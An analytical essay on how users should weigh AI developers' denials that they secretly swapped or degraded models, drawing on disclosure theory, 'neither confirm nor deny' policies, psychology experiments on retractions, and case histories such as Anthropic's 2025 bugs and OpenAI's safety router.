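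In the standard result, as Harbaugh and To (2005) describe it, people have to disclose even mediocre or bad news because others would otherwise suspect something worse. But the argument depends on demanding conditions: disclosure has to be free, and buyers have to be able to verify it and know that the seller has the information. Milgrom notes that his model even lets the buyer verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."

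An AI developer today meets few of these conditions. It has no easy way to prove to a user which weights produced an answer, so the user should not read much into the lack of proof. If such proof became easy and common, a company that declined to give it would look suspicious, like the seller of an unlabelled box. The audience also has to accept the proof. Netanyahu's videos were meant as disclosure, but many viewers treated them as more claims they could not check.

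### How credibility builds up and runs out

Most developers make many statements, and users can compare some of them with what happens later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and so has a reason to behave reliably. The theory also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

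Suppose users think a developer is equally likely to be always truthful or an opportunist that tells the truth on small matters 80% of the time. Suppose also that users discover every lie. After ten true statements on small matters, the odds that the developer is always truthful are 1/0.8^10, or about 9.3 to 1. That is a probability of about 90%, which a single discovered lie would reduce to zero.

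This is less reassuring if the opportunist is more patient. If it tells the truth on every small matter so that users will believe it on a large one, its record is identical to an honest developer's and the probability stays at 50%. Years of accurate release notes are therefore weaker evidence about a secret the developer has a strong reason to keep than about the next release note. The temptation to exploit users' trust is greatest when a lie would save a lot of money or avoid a scandal, which is also when people most want to rely on a denial.

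A denial that nobody can check also does nothing for a developer's reputation for honesty, because users never find out whether it was true. To build that reputation, a developer needs to make statements that outsiders or later events will test, including awkward ones. Admitting that a bug made the model worse helps, because an opportunistic developer would have had a motive to hide it.

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, separate honesty from good behaviour. The player in their model announces an action before taking it, and earns a reputation for keeping its word, whatever the action is. By that standard, a developer that announces it will cut a model's thinking time and then does so keeps its reputation for honesty, even if users dislike the change.

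### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments sometimes refuse to either confirm or deny a claim, a policy known as "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND). An official asked about a suspected informer, for example, gives the same reply whatever the truth is. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025) quotes the reasons for the policy that Robert Carswell, Northern Ireland's Lord Chief Justice, gave in 2003 in a case brought by Freddie Scappaticci, who had been publicly named as an agent.

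Carswell, a judge, reasoned that if the government confirms that a man is an agent, terrorists may kill him. If it denies it, they may suspect somebody else. Once the government has cleared one person, refusing to comment on the next suggests that he is an agent. And if it denied every allegation, "the denials would become meaningless and would carry no weight", as in the top row of the table.

A "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy is meant to keep the likelihood ratio at 1, so that the reply reveals nothing because it is equally likely for agents and for everyone else. In a freedom of information case about Greater Manchester Police, the Information Rights Tribunal explained that if the force denied holding information when it had none and gave the NCND reply when it had some, the public would soon work out that an NCND reply meant the force held information.

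Each truthful denial, however harmless it seems, makes the remaining "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) replies more revealing. Suppose a force holds records for 10% of requests and always gives the NCND reply in those cases. If it gives everyone else the same reply, a requester's estimate of the chance that it holds records stays at 10%. If it instead issues a plain denial for 80% of the requests where it holds nothing, an NCND reply raises that estimate to about 36%. This is why the Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* tells public bodies to use the reply every time for a given type of request, whether or not they hold the information.

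British agencies make exceptions to "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND). The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Mr Vincent Kearney (2) British Broadcasting Corporation V (1) Chief Constable* (2025) describes NCND as a practice, not a rule of law, and lists several departures from it. MI5 had admitted obtaining the journalist Vincent Kearney's communications data in 2006 and 2009 and breaching his rights, but it would neither confirm nor deny any other requests about him or his BBC colleagues. Kearney and the BBC argued that MI5 had already departed from the consistency it was relying on. MI5's lawyer replied that the agency should judge each case separately and had no reason to say more about allegations where it had not accepted that it acted unlawfully. Outsiders can infer that MI5 does not accept that it broke the law in the other cases, but they still can't tell whether it collected the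 data.

The policy does serious harm, often to people with no part in the secret. In April 1994 gunmen came through a hole in a Belfast peace line, one of the barriers between Catholic and Protestant districts, and shot dead Liam Paul Thompson, aged 25. Local people said they had warned the authorities about the hole that day, and they suspected that the police had colluded with the killers. The inquest opened in 1995. The coroner eventually agreed to keep police documents secret but wanted to release a short summary of one folder. The police chief accepted a revised version, but the government objected that it would breach NCND. The Supreme Court ruled against release, as The Irish Times reported in *UK court rules against release of Troubles-era information in far-reaching judgment* (2025). *Legacy Issues* (Deb, Murray and Tan, 2025) blames much of the delay of more than 30 years on how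 successive governments have handled such cases, including their blanket use of NCND. The policy has left the suspicion of collusion unresolved.

The problem is clearer in the case of the agent known as Stakeknife. After a nine-year police investigation, Operation Kenova's *Final Report* described his crimes as including torture and murder and urged the government to name him. The investigation's head, Iain Livingstone, told the UK Parliament that he did not want to undermine the principle of "neither confirm nor deny" but found the refusal in this case deeply frustrating. The UK Government answered that identifying agents risks harming national security, and that it would decide after the Thompson judgment. Even an exception limited to murderers would reveal information about other people, because if the government always named agents who had committed murder, declining to name a suspected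 murderer would suggest that he had not been an agent.

The "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) reply has also spread well beyond informers. Privacy International's *A Freedom of Information Case Study* (2018) describes asking police bodies for records about the purchase of IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast to identify nearby phones, and the rules for using them. All the police bodies gave the NCND reply. In *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, the First-tier Tribunal let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held taxi invoices for asylum seekers at a particular hotel.

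An AI developer could adopt a policy like this and never comment on rumours of a swap, but it would then have to stay silent even when a rumour was false and easy to rebut. Users might also take a sudden "no comment" from Anthropic to mean that its answer had changed, because the company has already said publicly that it never intentionally degrades its models.

### What makes some denials stronger

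The table treats the chance of a guilty denial as given, but the wording of a denial can change it. Grossman contrasts a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can settle, with one who names a medical school, which a phone call might disprove. Any developer can safely say "we care about quality." Saying "The snapshot released on 1 March has answered every request under this name since then" is riskier, because an engineer, a server log or a customer's saved answers might contradict it. A guilty developer is less likely to say it, so it is stronger evidence. But if a company swears only that the weights are unchanged, a listener can ask, like the apple buyer, why it left out the settings.

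Penalties for lying also make guilty parties less likely to deny what they did. In the US Supreme Court case *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had begun merger talks in late 1976, publicly denied them three times, and announced the merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The day after the ruling, the lawyer Lipton told clients in *No Comment* (1988) that the court had found such denials misleading but still allowed companies to say nothing.

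A rule like that makes a denial more believable and silence more suspicious. The Los Angeles Times' *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden* predicted that people would take a "no comment" as confirmation of a merger. Lawyers responded with a corporate version of NCND. In LexisNexis' *Disclosure in M&A* (2011), a lawyer advises companies to say "no comment" to every merger question, even when they have no deal pending. But in February 2014 Reuters quoted Talmon Marco, the head of the messaging company Viber, denying a deal days before Viber agreed to sell itself for about $900 million. Primack (2014), in *What 'no comment' really means in M&A*, argued that Marco should have declined to comment. Some readers objected that a chief executive's "no comment" amounts to a yes. That is true of executives who otherwise answer such questions.

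Penalties for silence are harder to design. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages makes the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation later. Punishing false denials may therefore do more for trust than punishing silence, though both depend on somebody finding out.

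A leak can expose a false denial. If being caught would cost a company ten times what it gains by lying, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. Suppose that each employee who knows about a swap has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 10% if five employees know and about 64% if fifty do.

A year without a leak is therefore some evidence against a swap, whatever the company has said. It lowers the original 20% probability to about 8% if a swap would need fifty people, but only to about 18% if it would need five. The calculation is rough because it treats employees as acting independently, although they sign the same confidentiality agreement and fear the same lawyers. By the same reasoning, a swap made by a few engineers in a routing file would probably be much easier to hide than a specially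 trained replacement.

Penalties and leaks do not help when a denial is sincere but mistaken. A company that has not yet found a bug will deny a problem as readily as one that has no bug, so for accidental faults the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however honest the company is. Evidence that the company looked properly before it answered would lower the ratio.

Finally, people start from different beliefs. Three users might put the chance of a swap at 5%, 20% and 60%. A neutral denial leaves their estimates as far apart as before. The test in the table lowers their estimates to about 0.3%, 1% and 7%, close enough that they might all keep using the service.

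The developer and the user may also disagree about what to expect from the test. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* deals with what people who start from different beliefs expect of one another. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the model was secretly replaced. A developer that knows it is innocent can expect the test to lower that estimate to about 5% on average, even allowing for the one time in twenty that an honest service fails. The user expects the estimate to stay at 20% on average, taking both possible results into account. So an innocent developer has a reason to want the test that the user does not share.

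This assumes that everyone accepts the test's error rates. A user who suspects that the developer can recognise the testers and give them the genuine model might think a dishonest company would pass 80% of the time. For that user, a pass lowers the 20% only to about 17%. Lowering it further would require a test that the developer could not distinguish from ordinary traffic.

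## What do experiments show about accusations, denials and perceived change?

By Bayes' rule, a denial that a liar would make as readily as an honest person should not change anyone's beliefs. People don't follow this rule so strictly. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how accusations and denials change opinions, usually by showing volunteers short texts about invented people or retired politicians. Other researchers have given people false descriptions of AI systems and recorded how they judged or used them. In these experiments, unlike in cases such as the rumours about Putin, the researchers know the truth, because they either made up the accusation or chose a scandal that really happened.

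### Accusations that somebody later withdraws

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues showed people newspaper headlines about strangers. Some were accusations ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some were accusations phrased as questions, some were denials, and some were neutral. Readers thought worse of the man in the headline after a question or a denial than after a neutral headline, according to *There was not, they did not*, a later paper on how people remember negated statements.

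That paper adds that questions and denials may do as much harm as a direct accusation. Jean-Noël Kapferer, who writes about rumours, says research found that innuendo was less persuasive than direct accusation but still left a negative impression, even when its source had little credibility. The two accounts disagree about the size of the harm, but both imply that people can think worse of someone because of a claim nobody has made.

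Questions may work as accusations because listeners apply the norms of ordinary conversation to them. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that people who overhear a leading question assume the questioner had some evidence for asking it. The Ukrainian adviser who asked about Putin's chin used this form, as does a user who posts "Has OpenAI quietly swapped the model?" Readers may assume there is evidence for the suspicion even though the question gives none.

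Some readers in Wegner's experiment first learned of the accusation from the denial. *There was not, they did not* therefore advises an accused politician to make no comment. This advice is sensible when few people know about the accusation, but it is less obviously right for a developer whose users are already complaining, because a denial wouldn't tell them anything new about the accusation.

Researchers have also studied accusations that people first believe and then learn are false. In a typical experiment, volunteers read that a warehouse burned down because someone had stored flammable materials carelessly. They later read a retraction. When asked why the fire spread so fast, many still mention the flammable materials. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

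False claims continue to influence people's beliefs after being corrected, but the effect is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = −0.05 after a correction. That is about 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If you picked one person who had read the corrected falsehood and one who had never seen it, the first would hold the more mistaken view about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the falsehood had no lasting effect.

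A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were on average unsuccessful (d = 0.11, not statistically distinguishable from zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, as did Simmons (2025) in *Meaningless Means #4*, who showed why the average was so low. Some of the studies measured how far a correction moved people, which counted as positive, and others measured how much of the false belief remained, which counted as negative. Simmons compared this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five pounds the dieter had hoped to lose but didn't.

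When Simmons separated the two kinds of result, people had corrected their beliefs (d = 0.48) but kept part of the error (d = −0.39). He warned readers not to rely on these averages either, because the underlying studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had combined different research approaches to judge how well debunking works, and repeated their conclusion. Simmons's reading seems better to me, because an average near zero hides the partial success of corrections that remove only some of the error.

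### When the target is a person or a company

Most of these studies are about events, but a withdrawn accusation against a person may do less lasting damage. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, gave American volunteers 27 short, mostly dull statements about a man called John. In one version, the thirteenth statement said he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the nineteenth retracted it. Other participants never saw the retraction, or read something harmless in place of the accusation. In this 301-person experiment, those who read the retraction liked John about as much as those who never read the accusation.

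In the second experiment, John was accused of kicking his dog in the head. This time, the retraction removed only about four fifths of the damage to his likability, based on the results in *Did he or didn't he?*. A third experiment, with a different accusation, found no lasting effect, as the first had.

Mickelberg and colleagues discuss one reason the evidence is so mixed, which is that an accusation may survive better when it fits what people already believe. In an earlier study by Emily Thorson, a false story about a candidate taking money from a convicted felon kept hurting the candidate after it was corrected, but only among supporters of the other party. John had no party or history that an accusation could fit, whereas many users already think AI companies cut corners to save money. I therefore expect a withdrawn accusation of a swap to affect people more like the story in Thorson's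 study than the one about John's affair, although none of these studies tested this.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested a case closer to that of a company facing an accusation. Their 435 participants, aged 18 to 32 and living in Britain, read a news report about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Three paragraphs later, another said that there was no evidence of this and that the factory complied with all standards. Each reporter was either a professional journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger who had misled readers before. After 45 minutes of unrelated tasks, participants rated statements, including one that the company should take responsibility.

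A credible accuser did more lasting harm and a credible retractor undid more of it, but only when participants learned how credible he was before, rather than after, reading his statement. If the same holds for rumours about AI models, exposing an accuser as unreliable after people have read the accusation will not help the company much.

Hey and colleagues' experiment has two limits. A reporter, not the accused company, retracted the accusation. Every group also read the accusation, so the results can show what strengthens or weakens its lasting effect, but not how much of that effect remains after a retraction.

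*Processing political misinformation* (2017) cites evidence that people care more about whether the source of a correction is trustworthy than about whether it is expert. This is a further disadvantage for a company that speaks for itself. A developer knows its own servers better than anyone else does, but users doubt that it is willing to tell them the truth.

A developer accused of secretly replacing a model may do better to explain what happened than only to deny the accusation. Nyhan and Reifler, two political scientists, told people about a fictional senator's sudden resignation and hinted at a link with a scandal investigation. The hint lowered opinions of the senator. Giving another reason for the resignation then countered the hint better than a denial did, even a denial backed by unusually strong evidence. A denial alone doesn't explain the event, so people may keep believing the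 only explanation they have heard.

Anthropic's first assurance about Claude Code was a bare denial of this kind, and its later account of what had gone wrong gave users the missing cause. But a developer that had swapped the model could invent a bug that explained the change just as well. A good explanation is more persuasive than a denial whether or not it is true, so users need some way to check it.

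### When the accusation is true

A guilty person can gain by calling genuine evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this gain the liar's dividend in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults.

Participants saw a real story about one of four former politicians, two from each party, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript and, in two of the studies, others watched the video. The politician either said nothing or gave a reply that the researchers had written. One reply suggested that nobody can know what is true when so much news is false. The other blamed political opponents and tried to rally supporters. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

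The table shows how much each reply changed support, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

| Study | Appeal to uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021, video | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| November 2022, text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022, video | no significant effect | +0.14 |
| Four studies combined, text | +0.17 | +0.21 |

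These effects are modest for an average voter but useful to a politician in trouble. In the 2021 study, 44% of people who read the story without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read either false claim. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

It is less clear that people believed the lie. Three of the studies found no significant change in belief in the scandal. The fifth asked more plainly whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% believed it, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. If we loosely treat these percentages as one person's probability, the appeal to uncertainty had a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. Participants treated a statement that was easy to make and impossible to check as weak evidence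 of innocence, when the ratio should have been close to 1.

Video was harder to deny than text, but Schiff and colleagues point out that the two conditions were not fully comparable. Politicians answering a text only had to call the story false, while those answering a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake. Denial worked against video only once, in 2022, just after an election. By then 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the 2021 study. Either the election or the greater familiarity with deepfakes might explain the result.

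Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again because they thought it was too early to call such claims ineffective. Some of the American footage had been familiar to viewers, and familiar things tend to seem truer. The researchers showed 182 people in a German sample, mostly students, one of two real clips of American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

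Both politicians received much higher leadership ratings after falsely claiming a deepfake than after apologizing. On a seven-point scale, one was rated 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other 4.07 and 3.01. The difference is roughly one standard deviation. In a text-based test in the American studies, an appeal to uncertainty had outperformed an apology by only 0.10.

Part of the gap probably arises because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms something that bears directly on leadership. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, but their analysis is consistent with this explanation, since only about a sixth of the lie's advantage came through viewers' belief that someone had manipulated the video. The experiment is good evidence that lying can work better than confessing, even when there is video, but it does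 not overturn the earlier finding that an appeal to uncertainty gains little over silence when there is footage.

For a developer, the nearest equivalent of a text story is a user's complaint that the model has got worse, and the nearest to video is a saved set of answers or a server log. The developer can also appeal to uncertainty by saying that answers vary at random and that people often imagine a decline. Because both statements are true in general, they would be useful to a company that had changed the model.

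The American studies are less informative about a simple denial. In the third study, with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared a simple denial, an appeal to uncertainty and an apology. The simple denial did not produce significantly more support than the apology, or significantly less than the appeal to uncertainty. No group saw a politician say nothing, so the study cannot show whether a simple denial is better than silence, which is the choice an AI company usually faces.

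In a further experiment, the same team found that a fact-check can remove the liar's gain. Fact-checkers can consult recordings of a politician's remarks, but for a closed model they would need cooperation from the company they were checking.

### Being told that an AI is better or worse

A rumour about an AI model differs from one about a senator because the people who hear it then use the model, and their expectations may change what they notice. Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 bear on this, though the AI systems in them were either far weaker than today's or did not exist.

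Thomas Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people solve word puzzles with and without what they believed was an AI adapting the task to help them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard throughout. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people expected to do better with the supposed AI and, after finishing, still believed they had. Those who expected more also solved more puzzles. This correlation does not show that a sham AI improves performance, because people who are good at puzzles may have higher expectations.

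In an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), 310 people talked to a chatbot that offered mental health support. The researchers told some of them that it had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The description changed how people experienced the same software, and a false rumour of a swap would have to do the same to make users perceive a change.

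But negative descriptions do not always lower people's expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Agnes Kloft and colleagues (2024) told participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would either help or hinder them, though again there was no AI. Participants expected to do well with it even after hearing that it would make them worse, apparently because their belief in AI outweighed what the experimenters told them. A one-hour experiment with first-time users cannot show whether someone who has used Claude or ChatGPT every day for a year would be equally hard to talk out of a good opinion, or quicker to notice when something is wrong.

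Expectation can also hide a real change. A user who has just read a confident denial may blame a bad answer on bad luck. Users who complained about Claude Code were right, so it would be a mistake to dismiss complaints because of placebo studies.

### Blind comparisons

Researchers usually control for expectation by hiding the labels. Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, does this on a large scale. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, votes for one and only then learns which was which. The votes show which model people prefer when they don't know its name. They provide little evidence of whether a regular user of one model would notice that it had changed since last month, because nobody asks the voters that.

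A test of that ability would show a user two answers to the same question, one from the old version and one from the new, and ask which is the new one. The user would have to repeat this many times, because even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. Someone who is guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 right about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be fairly good evidence of the ability.

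Failing a short blind test proves much less than passing one, because a user who fails may still be right about the model. A user who can tell the versions apart 70% of the time would score at least 15 out of 20 in only about 42% of attempts. With 50 pairs and a pass mark of 32, that user would pass about 86% of the time and a guesser about 3%.

The tester also needs both versions, and once a developer has withdrawn the old version of a closed model, only the developer can supply it.

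### An experiment on a developer's denial

In these studies, an accusation lowers people's opinion of its target, even when phrased as a question. A retraction undoes much of the harm, but not always all of it. A guilty politician can gain by calling true reports false, and a description can change how people judge a chatbot. None of the experiments tested a developer's denial of a swap on people using the model. It is therefore an inference that a false rumour of a swap would make an unchanged model seem worse, and that a denial would repair this.

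Researchers could test both at once with an open-weight model, whose weights they control. Participants would use an assistant for real tasks in two sessions, a few days apart. For half of them, the second session would run on a weaker model under the same name. Before that session, half of each group would read posts claiming that the company had secretly swapped the model, and the rest would read unrelated news about the company. The company would then say nothing, deny swapping the model, or deny it and publish the result of an outside test. That test would have to be genuine, so its result would contradict the denial in the groups with the weaker model.

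This makes twelve groups. The researchers would need about 390 people in each, or roughly 4,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of them at the usual 5% threshold. The larger 2022 study by Schiff and colleagues was close to that size. Detecting a difference of 0.1, which Walter and Tukachinsky's average would suggest for a corrected rumour, would require almost 19,000 people.

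Participants would rate the answers, estimate the chance of a swap and say whether they would keep using the service. The researchers would also score the finished tasks without knowing which group each came from, to tell whether the model was actually worse or only seemed worse. They would have to explain the deception to participants afterwards, as Schiff and colleagues did. Using an invented company would be easier, but participants would have none of the suspicion that real users have built up, so the denial would probably look more effective than it would be with real users.

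The most useful comparison would be between people whose model had stayed the same and people whose model had become weaker. If a denial without evidence raised ratings equally in both groups, it would correctly reassure the first group but mislead the second about a real decline. A denial accompanied by an outside test should raise ratings only in the first group.

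## When have AI developers changed a model without telling its users?

Users who complain that a model has changed are sometimes right. Between April 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor (which makes a programming tool) each confirmed that they had served something other than what users expected, usually after outsiders noticed. Some changes were accidents the companies had missed, and others were decisions they had announced vaguely, in small print or not at all.

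### Faults that users noticed first

In early August 2025, Claude users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback, and began investigating only late in the month. It eventually found three overlapping bugs.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines raised that share, which reached its 16% peak two days later. A user whose request went to the wrong server would probably stay on that server for the rest of the conversation.

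The second bug began on 25 August and came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The affected models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question could get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had this problem for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

Anthropic introduced the third bug while trying to fix another problem. Since December 2024, a workaround had stopped the software from dropping the most probable token. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote that code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The same prompt could now work on one request and fail on the next, which helps explain why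 users disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

Anthropic's first public figures were vague. In early September, it posted a notice that a bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). It published its full account on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared, and reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

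A fault can affect a small percentage of requests and still reach 30% of users. If each message had a separate 0.8% chance of hitting the fault, someone who sent 45 messages would have had about a 30% chance of hitting it at least once (1 − 0.992^45). This is only an illustration, because the real rate varied and the errors came in clusters. A user deciding whether to trust last month's work needs to know the share of users affected, but the early notice included only the share of requests.

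The notice also prematurely described the Sonnet 4 problem as resolved. Anthropic had fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of Google's Vertex AI until 16 September and was still being rolled out on Amazon's Bedrock when the full account was published. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in *Model output quality* (2025). I see no sign of concealment in this, since the remaining errors on those two platforms affected very few requests and the company was still investigating.

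In the full account, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders could not check that claim, but they could check some other parts of the account. Anthropic named the dates and the models, and it sent an example that reproduced the compiler bug to the engineers who had written the faulty algorithm. If Anthropic had invented an innocent cause, it would have risked those engineers contradicting it.

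Much the same thing happened in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Users started reporting worse results in early March, but Anthropic did not explain them until 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change that caused them. There were again three causes: the lower default effort, the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, and the instruction to write less, which Anthropic added after dealing with the other two. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no pattern.

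Some users backed their complaints with data. *Mystery solved* (2026) reports that in early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls (steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file). Another widely shared piece of evidence, a benchmark on which Opus 4.6 seemed to have dropped sharply, was much weaker. Critics objected that the later run had used a different set of tasks from the earlier one, and such a comparison is poor evidence even when the service really has got worse.

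Anthropic reversed its change to the effort setting on 7 April, fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It had told users about the lower effort when it made the change, and later added a startup notice and an effort selector. Most people kept the default, so announcing the change did little to prevent the complaints.

The investigation also explained a second complaint, that usage limits were running out too fast. Users who suspected the company of quietly cutting their allowance had noticed a real change but were wrong about its cause. When the bug deleted reasoning from a conversation, the text no longer matched the stored copy that would have reduced processing for the next request, so the service had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this made the limits run out faster.

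Anthropic's staff had trouble seeing the bug because they were not using quite the same product as the public. An internal experiment interfered with attempts to reproduce the bug, and a change in how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic promised that more of its employees would use the exact public version. OpenAI had adopted a similar remedy when users complained about its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes moving all internal use to the setup customers had and adding a command for sending feedback.

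### A name that covered a different model

Anthropic did not intend Claude to send Thai characters, but Meta chose which version of Llama 4 Maverick to enter in Chatbot Arena's public ranking. When Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second in the ranking. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that score, and it was different from the version people could download.

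Meta had mentioned in small print under a chart that the ranked model was tuned for conversation. Researchers who compared it with the downloadable version noticed that the ranked model wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. Within about three days, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had submitted a customised model. They then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta described the customised model as one of several variants it had experimented with, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

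The stand-in appeared in the ranking, where it gave a favourable impression of a model that users then could not get. No one who had selected Maverick received a cheaper model, which is the substitution users usually fear. This is one of the few cases here in which the company plainly gained from the confusion, since a high rank is good advertising.

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own programming model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within a day or so a user found an identifier in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed that it had started from that model, and said that its own further training accounted for most of the computing that went into the finished product. One of its founders said that not mentioning Kimi at launch was a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor's use was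 authorised.

People who chose Composer 2 did get Composer 2, so this was not a substitution. But some customers care which country or company a model comes from, and the launch gave them a false impression by leaving that out. Users who said it was "just Kimi" exaggerated, because extra training changes the weights.

### OpenAI's safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The plan was part of a response to reports that people in distress were turning to the chatbot.

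About three weeks later, people who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation, dates the discovery to 27 September. Data exchanged with ChatGPT's servers showed messages going to "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI had begun testing a safety router that might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. He added that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that users who didn't ask would have little sign of the switch. It also noted that OpenAI had first described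 this routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", which covers far fewer conversations than emotional topics in general.

OpenAI therefore confirmed that a different model had answered some messages under the name GPT-4o, and the company had arranged this on purpose. It had announced a version of the policy in advance, so the strongest accusation, that it had hidden the whole scheme, is wrong. But a user could have read the announcement on 2 September and still not known on 27 September that mentioning a bad day at work might cause another model to answer.

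In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user insisted that the real purpose of the switching was to save resources and claimed to have screenshots of harmless messages going to GPT-5. Such screenshots would show that the router sometimes switched without good cause, but they wouldn't establish OpenAI's motive, because an overcautious classifier would produce them just as readily as a plan to cut costs.

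The same thread quotes a help page that OpenAI had by then published to explain why "Used GPT-5" might appear in a conversation. So the company had added a visible label, although the user complained that it was hard to find in the mobile app. Another forum post, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, accused OpenAI of showing "GPT-4o" on the screen while GPT-5 answered, but did not explain how the writer knew. The reply said that the ChatGPT team did not monitor that forum.

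### GPT-5.6 and the smaller model

The disputes over GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 are harder to settle. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced on 12 July that changes would make GPT-5.6 Sol "more efficient across the board", so it would use less of people's allowances. Claims then circulated that OpenAI had temporarily lowered Sol's reasoning-effort setting.

Sottiaux's phrase fits both that claim and a harmless explanation equally well. A service can become more efficient because the model thinks less, or because engineers speed up the software while the model thinks as much as before. A user who saw shorter reasoning that week had a fair reason to be suspicious, but an announcement of greater efficiency is not an admission that OpenAI had lowered the setting.

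Another change to Sol that month is better documented. At launch, Codex gave the model a context window of 372,000 tokens. In mid-July this fell to 272,000, and users working on long projects noticed that Codex was summarising their conversations sooner and losing details. According to users who quoted his posts on X, Sottiaux said on 13 July that the larger window had been using more of people's subscription allowance than OpenAI intended, and that the larger window would return within days. In early August users were still asking for it back. The explanation was public, but for anyone who did not follow this one employee's posts, the reduction was a silent change.

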